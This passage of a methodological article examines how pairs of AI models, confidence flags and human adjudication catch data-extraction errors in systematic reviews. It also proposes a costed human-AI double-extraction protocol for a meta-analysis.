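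The models gave the same answer for 342 items (87%), and 94% of those answers were right. For the other 49 items, GPT-4 Turbo was right 41% of the time and Claude 50%. Disagreement was therefore a good sign that a model had made an error. A person who checked only the conflicts would look at one item in eight and reduce the error rate from over 10% for either model alone to about 5%. The remaining errors would be the 21 or so items on which both models gave the same wrong answer, although a few of these may be mistakes in the human reference standard.

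The same figures imply that neither model was right in about 9% of the conflicts. The person settling them must therefore be free to reject both answers.

Khan and colleagues also showed each model the other's answer and asked it to check that answer against the source. This settled 25 of the 49 conflicts, but only 76% of the agreed answers were right, so about six were wrong. The step saves a person 25 checks but raises the number of hidden errors from about 21 to 27, so it isn't worthwhile for items that matter.

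Newer models give a similar result. Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro extract 48 items from each of eight studies of repeat knee surgery in children. The models agreed on 342 of the 384 items (89%), and both were fully right on 315. The other 27 agreed answers were only partly right, usually because they left out a detail such as a range or a percentage. Of the 28 items on which both models were only partly right, 11 came from a single study.

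The paper's abstract reports a better result for the pair than this, with at least one model fully right on 365 items (95.1%), but the counts in the paper add up to 339 (88.3%), whether summed by study or by type of item. Even the higher figure would be little guide to the accuracy of the finished table, because someone still has to work out which model is right.

Some reviewers let an AI settle the conflicts as well. For *Efficacy and Safety of Vagus Nerve Stimulation for Hospitalized COVID-19 Patients*, four AI systems rated each trial's risk of bias. One of the four, Claude Opus 4.5, then combined the ratings for people to review, so it was judging its own answers. *ACT as Human* (2025) cites evidence that models tend to favour their own output, and found that checking worked better when a different model did it. A team that uses an AI to settle conflicts should at least choose one that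 did not produce any of the answers.

### When the AI flags its own doubtful answers

A single system can also refer its least certain answers to people. Ren and colleagues' system labels each entry high, medium or low confidence, based on how consistent its answers are when it rereads the article. In their test, it labeled 63 of the 804 entries medium or low. Only 20 of those 63 entries were correct, so checking them is worthwhile.

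But 71 of the 741 high-confidence entries were also wrong, so the labels flagged only 43 of the 114 errors (38%). Because the labels measure consistency, they can't flag a mistake that the model makes every time.

Ren's team added a rule that sends high-confidence entries to a person if the source is a blurry figure or different publications of the trial conflict. These problems accounted for 50 of the 71 remaining errors. If people corrected those 50 errors and all errors in entries with lower confidence labels, 97% of entries would be right. But the main results don't show how many correct entries the rule also flags, so it is hard to tell how much work the rule saves.

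Nowak, Borowiack and colleagues, in *Automated Quality Assurance for LLM-Assisted Evidence Extraction in Systematic Reviews*, describe a system that accepts some values, sends others to a person, and hides the least reliable ones so that the person has to fill in those items from scratch. Hiding doubtful values is a sensible way to avoid automation bias, because the person can't be swayed by an answer they never see.

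### What agreement proves

The more often two extractors make the same mistake, the less their agreement shows that an answer is correct. Suppose each gets 10% of 1,000 items wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 10 items, and if they give the same wrong answer on a fifth of those, about two errors will go undetected. If instead half of each extractor's errors are identical to the other's and the rest fall on different items, 50 errors will go undetected.

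| | Independent errors | Half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Items in conflict | 188 | 100 |
| Items in agreement | 812 | 900 |
| Agreed but wrong | 2 | 50 |
| Undetected errors, as a share of all items | 0.2% | 5% |

The pair that shares errors agrees more often (90% versus 81%), so a high agreement rate can be a bad sign. That pair also leaves fewer conflicts to settle, which makes the process seem to be going well.

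The two models in Khan's test were close to the right-hand column, since they shared roughly half their errors and agreed on a wrong answer for about 5% of items. People share errors too, which is one reason *Double data extraction was insufficient for minimizing errors in evidence synthesis* found that two students working together still left many mistakes. A person paired with an AI may do better than either kind of pair, because their errors come from different causes. But nobody seems to have measured how often a person and an AI make the same extraction error, which is the figure reviewers most need.

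### Estimating the errors that nobody found

If two checkers examine the same table separately, the overlap between the errors they find gives a rough estimate of how many they both missed. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count animals.

Suppose Ana and an AI check a finished table, and a third person confirms which of the flagged entries really are wrong. Ana has found 30 errors and the AI 24, with 18 in common, so together they have found 36. The AI caught 18 of Ana's 30, or 60%. If it catches 60% of all errors, then its 24 are 60% of the total, which must be about 40:

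total errors ≈ (30 × 24) ÷ 18 = 40

About four errors therefore remain. With numbers this small the estimate is rough, and a 95% confidence interval would allow for up to nine.

The calculation assumes that Ana's chance of finding an error doesn't depend on whether the AI found it. Usually it does, because some errors are easy for both to spot and others are hard for both. If the table also contained 20 errors that neither Ana nor the AI could spot, their counts would be the same, but the true total would be 60 and they would have missed 24. The estimate can also be too high if Ana mostly catches misinterpretations and the AI mostly catches omissions, because they then find fewer of the same errors than they would by chance. For errors in trial reports, an estimate that is too low is probably more common. A low estimate therefore doesn't show that the table is free of errors, though a high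 one is a good reason to recheck it.

### A protocol for the anxiety review

AI extraction with a human checker is good enough for background details, as long as the checker sees the source text and not just an AI's explanation. But a person and an AI should each independently extract the 360 numbers in the anxiety review's main meta-analysis.

The estimates below assume that the person needs 15 minutes for each of the 60 trials and that the person and the AI each get 10% of the numbers wrong, independently. Those error rates would produce about 68 conflicts.

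| Step | What happens | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Human extraction | Ana extracts the numbers and records the passage or table cell each one came from | 15 hours |
| AI extraction | The AI does the same, without access to Ana's answers | Under $20, plus time to write and test the instructions |
| Comparison | Software lists the conflicts and checks that every passage the AI quotes is in the article | A few minutes, after set-up |
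| Second look | Ana rereads the items in conflict, still without seeing the AI's answers | 2 hours, at two minutes each |
| Adjudication | Ben checks the remaining conflicts, mixed with 60 random items on which Ana and the AI agreed | 5 to 6 hours, at three minutes each |
| Log | Ben records who was wrong and why | 1 hour |

The AI cost is based on Vivekanantha and colleagues' test, in which GPT-5.2 cost about 25 cents per study. Using a second person instead of the AI would add another 15 hours.

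The second look takes the place of discussion. If Ana has made a simple slip, she will often notice it once she knows something is wrong with the item. She can't just adopt the AI's answer, because she hasn't seen it. Nobody seems to have tested this proposed step. If she corrects half of her errors, about 52 conflicts are left for Ben.

Ben sees two answers in random order and in the same format, each with its source passage but without any explanation written by the AI. He also sees the protocol's definition of the item, which he needs because a genuine quotation can support the wrong number, such as the 24-week score. He should open the full article whenever the passages aren't enough to decide, and he can reject both answers.

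The 60 agreed items in Ben's sample are a test for shared errors. If Ana and the AI shared half of their errors, about 5.6% of their agreed answers would be wrong, and the sample would have a 97% chance of including at least one. If their errors were independent, that chance would be about 14%.

The log should separate causes that need different remedies, such as a typing slip, a table that the AI's software dropped, a vague instruction and an ambiguous trial report. The team can also use the log to roughly compare Ana and the AI on the same items, as long as it compares their original answers. Both will look somewhat more accurate than they are, as in any scoring based mainly on disagreements.

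The team should also decide in advance when a problem needs more than Ben's decision:

- If Ben finds an error among the 60 agreed items, he checks the rest of the agreed items too. This takes about 12 hours.
- If the same cause appears in three trials, the team rewrites the instruction and rechecks that item in all 60. At three minutes each, this takes three hours.
- If the report doesn't contain enough information to settle a conflict, the team writes to the trial's investigators. This takes little work but may mean weeks of waiting.
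- If both answers are defensible, the team chooses a rule, applies it to every trial and reruns the meta-analysis with the other choice. If the conclusion changes, the review should report both results.
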